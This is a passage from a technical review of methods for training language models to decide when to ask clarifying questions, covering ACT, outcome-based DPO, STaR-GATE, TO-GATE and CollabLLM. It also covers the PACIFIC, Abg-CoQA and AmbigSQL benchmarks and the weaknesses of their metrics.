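Chen and colleagues use Gemini Ultra 1.0 as the classifier and prompt it with ten example conversations, each ending with a sentence such as "The last Assistant utterance is a clarifying question" or "The last Assistant utterance is a direct answer". For a new reply, the prompt also includes the table, passage or schema and the conversation so far, and Gemini completes the final sentence.

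They argue that classifying a reply as a question or an answer is much easier than recognizing ambiguity, and that seems right. A classifier can tell that "Which region are you asking about?" is a question without knowing whether the table has more than one region. In AmbigSQL, where every answer is a database query, a few lines of code could probably tell the two apart. They don't report the classifier's accuracy on the policy's replies. The closest evidence is that a different model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with PACIFIC's human action labels on 98.5% of the corpus replies. The policy's own replies may be messier, especially early in training.

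Misclassifying a question directly harms training. If Gemini classified "What kind of recorded investment are you asking about?" as an answer, that question would become the rejected reply, and an almost identical question from the corpus would be the preferred one.

Replies that both answer and ask are harder to classify because the classifier has only two labels. The policy might write, "$3,419, if you mean leases. Did you want loans instead?" A reply that lists both figures presumably counts as an answer, so it would lose on any turn that calls for a question. In a later paper, *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Maximillian Chen and colleagues (2025) drop the two-action restriction and let an assistant guess, answer several readings at once or ask. They argue that the right choice depends on the user's preferences and the setting, since a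 list of answers is awkward on a small screen or in a spoken conversation. A fixed action label for each turn can't reflect these differences.

### The user simulator

Gemini Ultra also simulates the user. For PACIFIC and Abg-CoQA, it first reads the conversation from the corpus and summarizes what the user wants to know. In one example from the prompt, about a company called Walletron, the summary lists five items, from the technology the company delivers to the change in its pro forma net income. In a second step, Gemini is given the summary it wrote, the table or passage, and the dialogue so far, including the policy's question, and it writes the user's next reply. Each step uses three handwritten examples.

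Chen and colleagues prefer the summary to the exact goal because it lets the simulated user respond more flexibly to whatever the policy asks. In the Walletron example, the summary also leaves out the answers. A simulated user who knew only that the goal was "$3,419" might state that figure, and the policy would then get a perfect score by repeating it.

For AmbigSQL, the simulator works from the target query instead of the summary. In the example that Chen and colleagues give the simulator, the user asks, "what is the county?" and the assistant asks whether they want a list of all the counties in the database. The user replies, "I'm looking for the county of the campus 'California State University-Chico'". This user is very cooperative, giving a complete and precise request even though the assistant guessed wrong about what was missing. With such a user, almost any question leads to the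 right query, so the outcome depends more on the policy's SQL than on the quality of its question.

The simulated user in the story about Meghan was less forthcoming and just said "No". A real person might well have added what they meant, and the off-topic question could then have led to a correct answer. Whether a question is labeled preferred or rejected therefore depends partly on how much the simulated user says.

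The simulator can also get the user's intention wrong. Suppose it replies "Loan receivables" to the question about the Americas. The policy reads the table correctly and answers "$6,726", which doesn't match the goal of $3,419. The whole dialogue becomes the rejected side, and training makes a correct answer to "Loan receivables" less likely. The summaries may add to this risk because they cover the entire conversation, so the simulator has to work out which of several wishes the question is about.

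Chen and colleagues don't report how often the simulator makes such mistakes, though they acknowledge that prompting a model for this purpose will occasionally lead to unwanted behavior. A basic check would be to have people read a few hundred simulated replies and mark whether each one expresses the user's actual goal. The check is especially important because the same simulator and classifier are also used in the evaluation. If the policy learns to suit the users Gemini simulates, its test scores will rise whether or not real users benefit.

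### The success test

The success test is different for each corpus:

| Corpus | What the test compares |
|---|---|
| PACIFIC | The words and numbers in the two answers (DROP F1) |
| Abg-CoQA | The meaning of the two answers, as measured by a small embedding model |
| AmbigSQL | The results of running the two queries |

Chen and colleagues describe these tests as task-specific heuristics and list them among the method's limitations, because every new domain needs its own definition of success and some engineering. They also don't give the value of the threshold $\varepsilon$. This hardly matters for AmbigSQL, where the results either match or don't, but for the other two corpora the threshold sets how much partial credit counts as success. A low threshold puts half-right answers on the preferred side, while a high one puts correct answers in unexpected words on the rejected side.

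In one example from PACIFIC, a user asked for a company's net profit or loss after tax. The passage gives it as "$(9.8) million", and the table gives the same loss in thousands, as "(9,819)". The corpus takes its answer from the passage. The SFT and ACT models both gave the figure from the table, and Chen and colleagues mark both answers as wrong, although they are correct. If a policy answered this way during training, its correct answer could become the rejected response in a preference pair.

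The embedding test for Abg-CoQA, by contrast, could accept a wrong answer if its threshold is lenient. In the pair about materialism, for example, the right answer and Gemini's rejected one both name idealism and are close in meaning. Comparing query results is the strictest of these tests, although two different queries can return the same rows by chance.

### Why "quasi-online"

Chen and colleagues call ACT quasi-online because its prompts, goals, action labels and default replies are fixed, while its sampled replies and simulated dialogues are new in every batch. ACT samples only one side of each preference pair from the policy, whereas fully online versions of DPO sample both.

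They give a practical reason for stopping at one: two samples from the same policy may well take the same action. If the policy asks with probability $m$ on a given prompt, two independent samples consist of one question and one answer with probability

$$2m(1-m).$$

This probability is never more than one half, and for a policy that asks 5% of the time it is 9.5%. That policy would have to generate 45 replies to have a 90% chance of producing both actions. Training lowers the probability further, because a policy that has learned to ask on a certain kind of request will rarely answer it directly. The fixed reply guarantees an alternative. For example, when the policy takes the wrong action, the corpus reply always provides the right one.

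A developer could get both actions by prompting the policy once to ask and once to answer. Chen and colleagues object that this would no longer compute the DPO objective. This is true if each reply keeps its own prompt in the loss, since the term $Z(x)$ cancels only when both replies belong to the same conversation. But if the developer removes the instruction after sampling and scores both replies on the original prompt, the result is a valid DPO loss. Algorithm 1 does the same thing with Gemini's replies. The drawback is that the replies would no longer be true samples from the policy without the instruction. A policy that never asks may produce a question when instructed to, but assign that question a very low probability once the instruction is removed.

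The fixed half of the data limits what the policy can discover. Chen and colleagues point out that their tasks have objectively right answers and that few trajectories lead to them. If the user wants the average of the two figures for the Americas, there are few ways to write half the sum of 3,419 and 6,726, so a successful simulation may reproduce the corpus dialogue almost word for word. The effect is even stronger when the request is clear and the answer is short. A correct response from the policy is then often identical to the corpus reply, and replacing the preferred side with it leaves the pair unchanged. Most of what the second phase adds then comes from the policy's mistakes, so it should add less as the policy improves.

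The policy can explore different questions, but not the choice between asking and answering. On a turn labeled as ambiguous, a guess is automatically treated as the rejected response, even if it would have worked, so the simulated dialogues can't correct a wrong label.

### Settings and cost

Chen and colleagues train all of Zephyr's parameters on one machine with eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. Their longest run used 250 PACIFIC conversations and took about 16 hours, or 128 GPU-hours, for 12 passes through the data. They use a batch size of 4 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The paper lists two values of $\beta$ for AmbigSQL, 0.01 (which also worked best on PACIFIC) and 0.5, and none for Abg-CoQA, so one of the AmbigSQL entries is probably a mistake. Anyone reproducing the results would have to test both values.

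The calls to Gemini add to this. The longest run makes 12 passes over 1,923 training examples, which produces about 23,000 sampled replies, and the classifier must process each one. Its prompt is long because each of the ten examples in it includes its own table and passage. The user simulator runs much less often. If the 250 conversations resemble the rest of PACIFIC, only about 250 of the training examples call for a question, so the whole run needs at most 3,000 simulated dialogues.

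Chen and colleagues note that some researchers can't use commercial models because of cost or privacy. A hospital or bank, for example, may not be allowed to send its users' conversations to an outside company. Such organizations are also among those that find it hard to collect large amounts of dialogue, which is the situation ACT was designed for. But Algorithm 2 doesn't require Gemini. An open model running on the organization's own machines could classify the replies and play the user, although its prompts would need to be tested again and its mistakes would go into the training pairs, as Gemini's do.

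## Letting the outcome of the conversation decide which reply is preferred

ACT rejects every guess on a turn labeled as ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues don't use that label. They test each candidate reply on several simulated users who typed the same request but want different answers, and prefer the reply that leaves the most users with the right answer.

The experiments use short factual questions with no accompanying document, so the model must answer from memory. The training requests come from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches for which up to five annotators looked for an answer in Wikipedia. A search has several correct answers if the annotators interpreted it differently. Each distinct answer defines one simulated user.

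### From several users to one preference

Let $x$ be the request and $y_1, \dots, y_k$ the answers that $k$ users want. The procedure for one request is as follows:

1. A model trained by SFT to ask writes six clarifying questions. Another model, trained to answer, gives its single most likely direct answer $\hat y$.
2. For each question $q$ and each user $i$, a user simulator receives $x$, $q$ and $y_i$ and writes that user's reply $a_i$.
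3. An answering model reads $x$, $q$ and $a_i$, but not $y_i$, and gives a final answer $\hat y_i$.
4. Each candidate's score is the share of users it satisfies, where $\text{EM}$ (exact match) is 1 if two answers are the same and 0 otherwise:

$$S(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{EM}(\hat y_i, y_i), \qquad S(\hat y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{EM}(\hat y, y_i).$$

5. In any two candidates, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred reply. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, because it saves the user a turn.

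DPO then trains on the resulting pairs. Seven candidates make at most 21 pairs, and only six of these compare a question with an answer. The other fifteen compare two questions.

Each user wants a different answer, so a direct answer can satisfy at most one of them. To be preferred, a clarifying question must satisfy at least two users if the direct answer satisfies one, or at least one user if the direct answer satisfies none.

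One of the test requests makes a good example. It asks when "the queen" became queen of England, and the corpus gives dates for Victoria (20 June 1837), Elizabeth II (6 February 1952) and Anne (1 May 1707). A Llama2-7b model trained on double-turn preferences asked, "Which specific queen are you referring to?" Each simulated user named a queen. The system then gave the right dates for Victoria and Elizabeth, but 8 March 1702 for Anne. Suppose that the direct answer would have been "6 February 1952":

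| First reply | Victoria | Elizabeth II | Anne | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "6 February 1952" | wrong | right | wrong | 1/3 |
| The question, with the dates above | right | right | wrong | 2/3 |
| The question, if the model also gets Victoria's date wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 1/3 |

With the dates the system gave, the question wins by two users to one. If the answering model didn't know when Victoria came to the throne, the question would only tie with the direct answer, which would then be preferred. An ambiguity label would favor a question in both cases, but the double-turn preference depends on what the model knows. So does the smaller of Tang and colleagues' two answer sets.

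The score also depends on the accuracy of the annotated answers. Anne did become queen of England on 8 March 1702, but the corpus gives the date of the union with Scotland, when she became queen of Great Britain. With a corrected annotation, the question would have satisfied all three users.

Outcomes can also separate a useful question from a useless one when a rater who saw only the questions might find both reasonable. On their conference poster, Zhang and colleagues give the example of two users who ask "Who is the highest paid football player?", one meaning soccer and the other American football. If the model asks which sport they mean, both get the right answer. If it asks whether they have a specific time period in mind, the reply is "Currently", and the model names Cristiano Ronaldo, which is wrong for the user who meant American football.

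### The simulated users

Each distinct answer counts as one user, however rare the interpretation behind it. NQ-Open lists two answers for the weight of a 2004 Chevy Cavalier, one in kilograms and one in pounds. Asking which unit the user wants could satisfy both "users" and so score higher than a correct answer in pounds, though few people would want to be asked. A developer who knew how common each interpretation was could weight the users accordingly, and clarifying questions would then be preferred less often when nearly everyone means the same thing.

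About 90% of NQ-Open's training searches have only one distinct answer and so only one simulated user. For these searches, a clarifying question is preferred only when the direct answer is wrong and the exchange with the user leads to the right one. Many of the pairs that compare asking with answering may therefore have little to do with ambiguity.

The simulation is much larger than ACT's. Zhang and colleagues have 64,584 training requests, and using them all with six questions each takes at least 387,000 simulated exchanges. They train a user simulator for this instead of paying for GPT-4. They use GPT-4 to simulate the user only in the evaluation. Unlike in ACT, the policy therefore never trains with the simulator used to test it.

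### What the model gains by choosing

The test set is the one from AmbigQA, a corpus that re-annotates part of NQ-Open and adds answers for readings the original annotators missed. Of the 1,960 test questions, 788 have one answer and 1,172 have an average of 3.7 answers.

Answer F1 compares the set of answers the model gives its users with the set of correct answers. In the example of the queens, the direct answer is only one of the three correct answers (precision 1, recall 1/3), so its F1 is 0.5. The question leads to three answers, two of them correct, so its F1 is 0.67. In general, a correct direct answer to a request with $k$ correct answers has an F1 of $2/(k+1)$, and a question that satisfies $m$ users has an F1 of $m/k$ if the model gives each user a different answer. When $k$ is at least two, the question has the higher F1 exactly when it satisfies two or more users, so the tie rule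 and the test measure agree.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models in several versions. The table gives answer F1 out of 100, with the mean number of model turns in parentheses:

| | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 (1) | 24.8 (1) | 21.1 (1) |
| Chooses, SFT only | 21.3 (1.12) | 28.2 (1.40) | 20.3 (1.43) |
| Chooses, DPO on outcomes | 24.3 (1.56) | 29.1 (1.57) | 24.6 (1.61) |
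| Always asks, SFT only | 25.9 (2) | 31.5 (2) | 28.8 (2) |
| Always asks, DPO on outcomes | 32.8 (2) | 36.5 (2) | 33.9 (2) |

Sampling several direct answers, up to the number of correct ones, barely changes the score of the model that always answers (21.4 for Llama2), so producing more answers doesn't fully explain the advantage of asking.

With Llama2, DPO raises the score of the model that chooses between asking and answering by 3.0 points. The model asks on 56% of requests instead of 12%, which adds an average of 0.44 turns per request. Asking on every request adds another 0.44 turns and raises the score by a further 8.5 points.

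Some of the 3.0 points would come from asking more often, regardless of which requests the model asks about. Zhang and colleagues checked this with a control that asks equally often but about randomly chosen requests. With Llama2, the control's F1 was 23.4, so choosing the requests well added only 0.9 points. It added 0.6 for Llama3 and 1.0 for Gemma. The choices were somewhat better than these gains suggest. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the model made the right decision, on the rule that it should answer directly only when the request is unambiguous and its own answer is correct. Llama2 was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the random control.

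The table allows a tougher comparison. Suppose a developer sends a random 56% of requests to the Llama2 model that always asks and the rest to the one that always answers. The expected F1 is

$$0.56 \times 32.8 + 0.44 \times 21.1 \approx 27.7,$$

which is 3.4 points higher than the choosing model at the same number of turns. The same calculation gives 31.5 for Llama3 and 28.9 for Gemma, again above the choosing models. If every additional turn cost a fixed number of F1 points, the best policy for Llama2 would be to ask every time at any price below 11.7 points and to answer every time at any price above it. The choosing model wouldn't be best at any price.

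The random control used the choosing model's own questions and direct answers and performed almost as well as that model, so the weakness is probably in the questions and answers rather than in the decision about when to ask. A model that has learned both may do each less well than a specialist. The comparison is a little unfair, since the coin toss needs two specialized models for the first reply and the choosing model is a single model. Even so, it makes these results weak evidence for training a single model to choose, although DPO improved that model in all three cases.

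### Hints in the simulated replies

The benefit of always asking is suspiciously large on the 788 unambiguous questions, where asking with outcome-based DPO raises Llama2's F1 from 25.4 to 38.3. This 12.9-point gain exceeds the 11.4-point gain on the ambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general.

Their examples suggest a less welcome explanation. When asked who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014, the model that always answers named only Kailash Satyarthi. The model that always asks responded, "Which individual or organization won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014?", which only repeats the question. The simulated user replied, "The individuals who won", and the system then named both Satyarthi and Malala Yousafzai. In another example, the user asked how many islands the Federated States of Micronesia include. The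 answer changed from 600 to the correct "607 islands and islet" after the simulated user mentioned "all the islands and islets".

The simulator can give such hints because it receives the correct answer. In the evaluation, Zhang and colleagues discard replies that contain the answer word for word, but this filter misses hints such as a plural or an unusual word. A real person who asks who won the prize doesn't know that two people shared it. The scores for always asking are therefore probably too high, though the examples don't show by how much.

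Hints can affect training too, since the trained simulator also works from the answer. When a search has only one simulated user and the direct answer is wrong, a question that draws out a hint becomes the preferred reply. DPO may then teach the policy to ask for information that only a simulated user has.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) says that unconstrained user simulators commonly disclose too much, and instead ties the simulated user to a set of preferences. Constraining the simulator is fairly easy with AmbigQA, which includes a rewritten question for each reading. The simulator could work from "When did Victoria become queen of England?" without seeing the date.

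### Three ways to label the same questions

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether outcomes are a better source of preferences than the usual ratings. For the models that always ask, they took the same candidate questions and ranked them in three ways before running DPO:

| Ranking of the questions | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
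| Likelihood of the correct answers | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Exact match | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The reward model is Starling-RM-7B-alpha, which its developers trained on more than 3.8 million preferences between single replies. It scores a question without any information about what comes next. On Llama3, DPO with its rankings did slightly worse than SFT alone. On all three models, DPO with exact-match rankings scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than DPO with the reward model's rankings.

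The likelihood ranking also simulates the users' replies, as Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues did in *STaR-GATE* (2024). It then adds up the probabilities that the answering model gives to the correct answers, instead of checking which answer the model produces. This rewards a question for raising a correct answer's probability from 1% to 10%, even if the user still gets a wrong answer. That may be why the likelihood ranking trails exact match, by 5.6 points on Llama2 but only 0.6 on Llama3. Probabilities still carry information when every final answer is wrong and exact match scores them all zero. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) combines the two kinds of signal in reinforcement learning, adding a likelihood-based reward for each question to the F1 of the final answer.

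This comparison supports judging the quality of a question by the outcome of the conversation. It doesn't test when a model should ask, because these models ask every time.

### The cost of putting both jobs in one model

In all these results, one model writes the first reply and a separate model answers after the user has replied. A deployed assistant would normally be a single model. Zhang and colleagues built one by merging the weight changes from the model that always asks and the answering model. Its F1 was lower for all three base models:

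| | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Merged model | 28.7 | 34.6 | 31.4 |

The merged models still did better than the pairs of separate models whose questions a reward model had ranked, though by only 0.4 points with Llama2. Merging is a shortcut, and training one model on both tasks might lose less performance.

A weaker answering model also makes some of the preferences out of date, because the pairs reflect which questions were worth asking when the separate model gave the final answers. If the merged model can no longer give Victoria's date, the question about the queen only ties with the direct answer, but the training pair still marks the question as preferred. A developer who wants one model would do better to score the simulated conversations using that model's own answers.

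### STaR-GATE and TO-GATE

Other methods use simulated outcomes to train a model to ask better questions, but not to decide whether to ask. In STaR-GATE, the user makes an everyday request, such as for a pasta recipe, and the right response depends on the user's tastes and circumstances. Andukuri and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 110 user profiles and combined them with 550 requests. For each combination, GPT-4 saw both the profile and the request and wrote a "gold" response $g$.

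The model being trained, Mistral 7B, sees only the request $t$. It holds ten simulated conversations with a larger model that plays the user, and training keeps the conversation $s$ that makes the gold response most likely under the original model:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s}\, \log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s).$$

Andukuri and colleagues train the next version of Mistral with SFT on the questions in $s^*$ and a final response to that conversation, masking the simulated user's words in the loss. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

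Better questions account for only part of the improvement, most of which seems to come from learning to use what the user says. When the original model wrote the final responses from the trained model's conversations, the win rate was at most 57%, and it fell back to 50% after a third round.

STaR-GATE doesn't compare asking a question with answering immediately. Every training conversation begins with questions and has a length set in advance, up to three exchanges. A model trained on the questions alone lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions, and its win rate fell. Including final responses in the training data prevents this, but it doesn't teach the model to recognize when a request needs no question.

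Dou and Liu (2026), in *TO-GATE*, turn the same setup into preference pairs. They also simulate ten conversations, but keep both the best and the worst according to the likelihood of the gold response. After a round of SFT on the best ones, DPO trains the model to prefer the best conversation's questions to the worst one's. A second DPO loss does the same for the final responses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{questions}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{responses}}.$$

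With $\lambda = 2$, the setting they use, the responses have two thirds of the weight. GPT-4 again compared each trained model with the untrained one, this time with the two responses in both orders:

| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | 73.8% | 77.8% |
| DPO without SFT | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| TO-GATE | 83.2% | 81.5% |

Training with DPO alone did worse than training the model to imitate the best conversations. Dou and Liu blame noise in the simulated dialogues and say SFT gave the model a better start. Running the comparisons in both orders was sensible, because the Mistral model trained with DPO alone won 73.7% of them in one order and 49.0% in the other.

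It is unclear whether the loss for the responses conditions each response on its own conversation. Dou and Liu write both responses as if they followed from the task alone, but the model produced them after two different conversations. If the loss leaves out the conversations, it trains the model to personalize a response without the information it needs. If the loss includes them, the two prompts differ and $Z$ no longer cancels.

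In TO-GATE, as in STaR-GATE, the model asks questions in every conversation. Both sides of each preference pair contain questions, so TO-GATE trains the model to ask better questions and use the replies, but not to choose between asking and answering.

### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, leave the form of the reply open. The model can ask, answer or do some of both, and its reward depends on how the conversation goes from there. For a reply $m$ to the conversation so far, $h$, and a user with goal $g$, the reward is an average over simulated continuations $f$:

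$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big].$$

CollabLLM's reward, $R^*$, adds the success of the final solution to a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, then subtracts a length penalty of $\min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}, 1)$. For coding and mathematics, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so the penalty is half a point at 1,000 tokens and reaches its maximum of one point at 2,000. Zhang and colleagues consider the number of turns only when scores tie. In CollabLLM, a question can rank below a slightly less successful answer if the conversation it starts is long enough.

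To limit computation, Wu and colleagues simulate only the next two turns and average the reward over three continuations per reply. DPO then trains the model to prefer the replies with higher rewards. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) likewise simulates the conversation for a limited number of steps from each candidate reply and has an evaluator score the results.

In one coding task, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words with the Python library NLTK. The untrained model writes the function at once, but it also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. CollabLLM first asks about the user's requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, and both replies scored zero on a test of immediate success. The reward based on future turns was clearly higher for the questions, which led to a working function.

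CollabLLM can therefore train the choice to ask, but only indirectly. A preference pair trains this choice only when one candidate reply asks a question and the other answers, and the method doesn't guarantee such pairs. The reward for interactivity may also favor questions when the request is already clear.

Wu and colleagues tested the choice on Abg-CoQA with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had trained only on coding conversations:

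| | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers when it is clear | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 90.4% | 53.3 |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% | 55.1 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% | 56.6 |

CollabLLM asks for clarification about three times as often as the base model on both ambiguous and clear questions. Training also widened the gap between the two rates from 7 to 25 percentage points, so the model did learn to tell the two kinds of question apart better. But most questions in Abg-CoQA are clear, and CollabLLM asks unnecessarily on more than a quarter of those. This is why its macro F1 rises by less than two points and stays below that of GPT-4o, which rarely asks.

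CollabLLM is the only method in this section that was also tested with people. Wu and colleagues had 201 paid participants write a document with one of three assistants. Those working with CollabLLM took 10.4% less time than those with the base model, and 15.6% less than those with a base model prompted to ask questions. Some praised CollabLLM's questions for raising things they hadn't thought of, while one complained of having to repeat information. A request for a blog post or a story leaves far more undecided than a factual question does, so these time savings may not carry over to requests with only two or three possible interpretations.

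## Test tasks and measures for asking and answering

Chen and colleagues test ACT on three corpora. In each, a request has a definite right answer once the user's meaning is clear.

| | PACIFIC | Abg-CoQA | AmbigSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Financial tables and text | Reading passages | Databases |
| Size | 19,008 turns in 2,757 conversations | 8,615 questions on 3,968 passages | 14,000 training and 2,068 test requests |
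| Share that calls for a question | 13.0% | 11.5% | 50% |
| Answer metric | DROP F1 (overlap in words and numbers) | Similarity of meaning | Execution match (same query result) |

### PACIFIC

Deng and colleagues made PACIFIC from TAT-QA, a set of separate questions about financial reports. Postgraduate students in finance and similar subjects arranged the questions about each report into a conversation and shortened them, so that a question repeated for another region became "How about that for EMEA?" A student made a request ambiguous by leaving out one of its details. A second student, playing the assistant, asked for it, and the user's next turn supplied it. In the dialogue about recorded investments, the missing detail was "lease and loan receivables", which is why that user wanted an average.

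Each of these replies counts as a separate turn labelled clear, and together they make up roughly 15% of all clear turns. Choosing to answer them is easy, because a model only has to detect that the assistant has just asked a question. Working out the answer can be harder, since more than a third of the turns in PACIFIC need arithmetic.

The scores for ACT come from the corpus's public development set, in which 320 of 1,982 turns (16.1%) call for a question. Chen and colleagues seem to have used the same set to choose ACT's final checkpoint, so the scores may be slightly too high. The effect is probably small, since they chose the checkpoint by reward margin and not by the scores they report.

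### Abg-CoQA

For *Abg-CoQA*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) started from CoQA, a collection of conversations about stories, exam texts, news and Wikipedia articles. Few of its questions are ambiguous. To find more, they looked for questions that a model answered correctly with the full conversation but got wrong with a shortened one, and showed annotators only the last turn or two. In one conversation about *Out of Africa*, the user asks, "What did she do?" "She" could be Meryl Streep or the character she plays. About half of the ambiguous questions in a sample of 50 had an unclear reference like this. The others were unclear about the time, the event or the type of answer.

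For each ambiguous question, annotators wrote a clarifying question, the replies a user might give (usually two), and the answer that follows from each reply. Chen and colleagues run a separate conversation for each interpretation, so a model that guesses can't be right every time. This is a stricter test than PACIFIC and AmbigSQL allow, because they have only one goal per request and a lucky guess gets full marks.

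Guo and colleagues scored answers by word overlap, while Chen and colleagues use the same embedding model as in ACT's success test. The embedding scores are hard to interpret because wrong answers on the same topic also score well above zero. In the earlier version of Chen and colleagues' paper, one DPO baseline had 88.0% accuracy and a macro F1 of 46.8, which is consistent with a model that never asked a clarifying question when it should have. Its final answers still scored 70.9 out of 100 on the embedding measure.

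### How Gemini made AmbigSQL

To have Gemini Ultra rewrite Spider's clear requests as vague ones, Chen and colleagues gave it the database schema, the target query, the original request and five worked examples of one of three kinds of ambiguity:

- The information wanted is unclear. "Show details about singers ordered by age from the oldest to the youngest" doesn't specify which details.
- The population is unclear. A request for "which ones" live in Indiana doesn't say whether the user means professionals, customers or someone else.
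- The presentation is unclear. "Show name, country, age for all singers ordered by age" leaves open whether the oldest or the youngest comes first.

Gemini made the presentation vague if the query arranged its results in some way. Otherwise, the kind of vagueness was chosen at random from the other two. The corpus keeps every clear request alongside its vague version, so the two are equally common.

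Supplementing a vague request with the corpus's clarifying question and the user's reply raised Gemini Ultra's share of correct queries from 31.2% to 77.0% and the smaller Gemini Pro's from 28.5% to 68.7%.

The size of this gain depends a lot on how the user replies. When the assistant asks what the user would like to know about the singers, the user says, "How many singers do we have?", which is the full original request from Spider. A model can ignore the earlier conversation and translate this reply into SQL, and Chen and colleagues note that the results with clarification come close to published results on Spider. A real user might say only "the number", and the model would have to combine that with the first request. The simulated user gives equally complete replies, so after a clarifying question, AmbigSQL mostly tests whether a model can write SQL.

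### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of requests on which the model takes the right action. When few requests are ambiguous, a model can score well without ever asking. Macro F1 corrects for this by scoring each action separately. Precision for asking is the share of the model's questions that the request called for, and recall is the share of ambiguous requests on which it asked. F1 combines the two:

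$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \text{macro } F_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F_1^{\text{ask}} + F_1^{\text{answer}}\big).$$

Suppose that 15 of 100 requests are ambiguous, and compare three invented models:

| | Asks on ambiguous requests | Asks on clear requests | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 of 15 | 0 of 85 | 85% | 45.9 |
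| Asks freely | 12 of 15 | 12 of 85 | 85% | 76.1 |
| Asks rarely | 6 of 15 | 0 of 85 | 91% | 76.1 |

The model that never asks has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 1 for answering, which gives an F1 of 0.919. Its F1 for asking is zero, so the mean of the two scores is about 0.46. The model that asks freely has the same accuracy but correctly asks about most of the ambiguous requests.

Chen and colleagues report a real case in the earlier version of their paper. With ten example conversations in its prompt, Gemini Ultra had 84.5% accuracy on PACIFIC but a macro F1 of only 49.4. A model that never asked would have scored 83.9% and 45.6. Gemini's scores fit a model that asked on 12 of the 320 ambiguous turns and on none of the clear ones. The same counts also reproduce the paper's figure of 77.9 for a version of F1 that weights each action by its frequency.

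Macro F1 has a flaw too, because it doesn't show which kind of error a model makes more often. The models in the last two rows of the table both score 76.1, but one asks a needless question on 14% of clear requests, while the other guesses on 60% of ambiguous ones. An online shop and a hospital might well prefer different models, and they couldn't choose between these two by macro F1 alone.

The score also depends on how common ambiguity is in the test. If half the requests were ambiguous, as in AmbigSQL, the model that asks freely would score 82.9 without any change in its behavior. The share of its questions that are unnecessary would fall from half, as in the table, to 15%. A model that asks mostly necessary questions on AmbigSQL could therefore annoy people with unnecessary ones in a setting where most requests are clear.

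### Three ways to score the answers

Action scores don't measure whether the model's output is correct. Chen and colleagues add three scores for content, all using the corpus's own metric.

The turn-level score compares the model's immediate reply with the reply in the corpus. The score is low when the model guesses instead of asking a clarifying question, or asks a needless question instead of answering "$3,419", because the two replies have little in common. It is also low when the model answers a clear request wrongly. But it measures the quality of questions poorly. The corpus question about the Americas is "What kind of recorded investment are you asking about?" By simple word overlap, "Do you mean leases or loans?" gets an F1 of 0.13, because the two share only the word "you". "What kind of region are you asking about?" gets 0.82, though the user has already named the region.

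The trajectory-level score compares the final answer of a simulated conversation with the user's goal, as ACT's training does. If the model asks about the Americas, learns that the user means leases and answers "$3,419", it scores 1.0, however it worded the question. A low score means that users end up without the right answer, but it doesn't show whether the model guessed wrongly, asked a useless question or misread the table.

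When a model answers a clear request at once, its turn-level and trajectory-level scores are the same by definition, which gives a quick check on published figures. Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro, when prompted to reason in writing first, scored 66.3 at the turn level on PACIFIC but only 17.1 at the trajectory level. Just 16% of the turns are ambiguous, so the trajectory-level score should have been at least about 50 even if the model had failed on every ambiguous turn. The earlier version of the paper gives 55.7 and 52.8 for the same type of prompt. The 17.1 probably comes from a scoring error, perhaps because the written reasoning got mixed up with the answer, and it shouldn't count as evidence that the model can't hold a conversation.

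The post-clarification score is the trajectory-level score for only those conversations in which the model asked a clarifying question. It shows when a model asks but can't use the reply, a failure that the trajectory-level score can hide because most conversations contain no clarifying question. On PACIFIC, Gemini 1.5 Pro with a standard prompt had a trajectory-level score of 58.7 and a post-clarification score of 49.7. With a prompt that had it first state whether the request was ambiguous, its trajectory-level score rose to 61.1, but its post-clarification score fell to 18.9.

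### Each model picks its own test

The post-clarification score is flawed because a model's own questions determine which conversations count. Suppose two models are equally good at using a reply. Both answer correctly 90% of the time when the answer is a single cell of the table, and 30% of the time when it needs a calculation. There are ten ambiguous requests of each type. One model asks only about the single-cell requests and scores 90. The other asks about all twenty and scores 60, although it was right to ask each time.

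Needless questions also distort the score. The definition covers every conversation with a clarifying question, even if the original request was clear, so a model can raise its average by asking about easy, clear requests.

When a model rarely asks, there are few conversations to average, which is presumably why Gemini Ultra has no post-clarification score on PACIFIC. Chen and colleagues don't report how many conversations the other models' scores are based on, so it's hard to tell how much of a difference between two models comes from skill and how much from selection.

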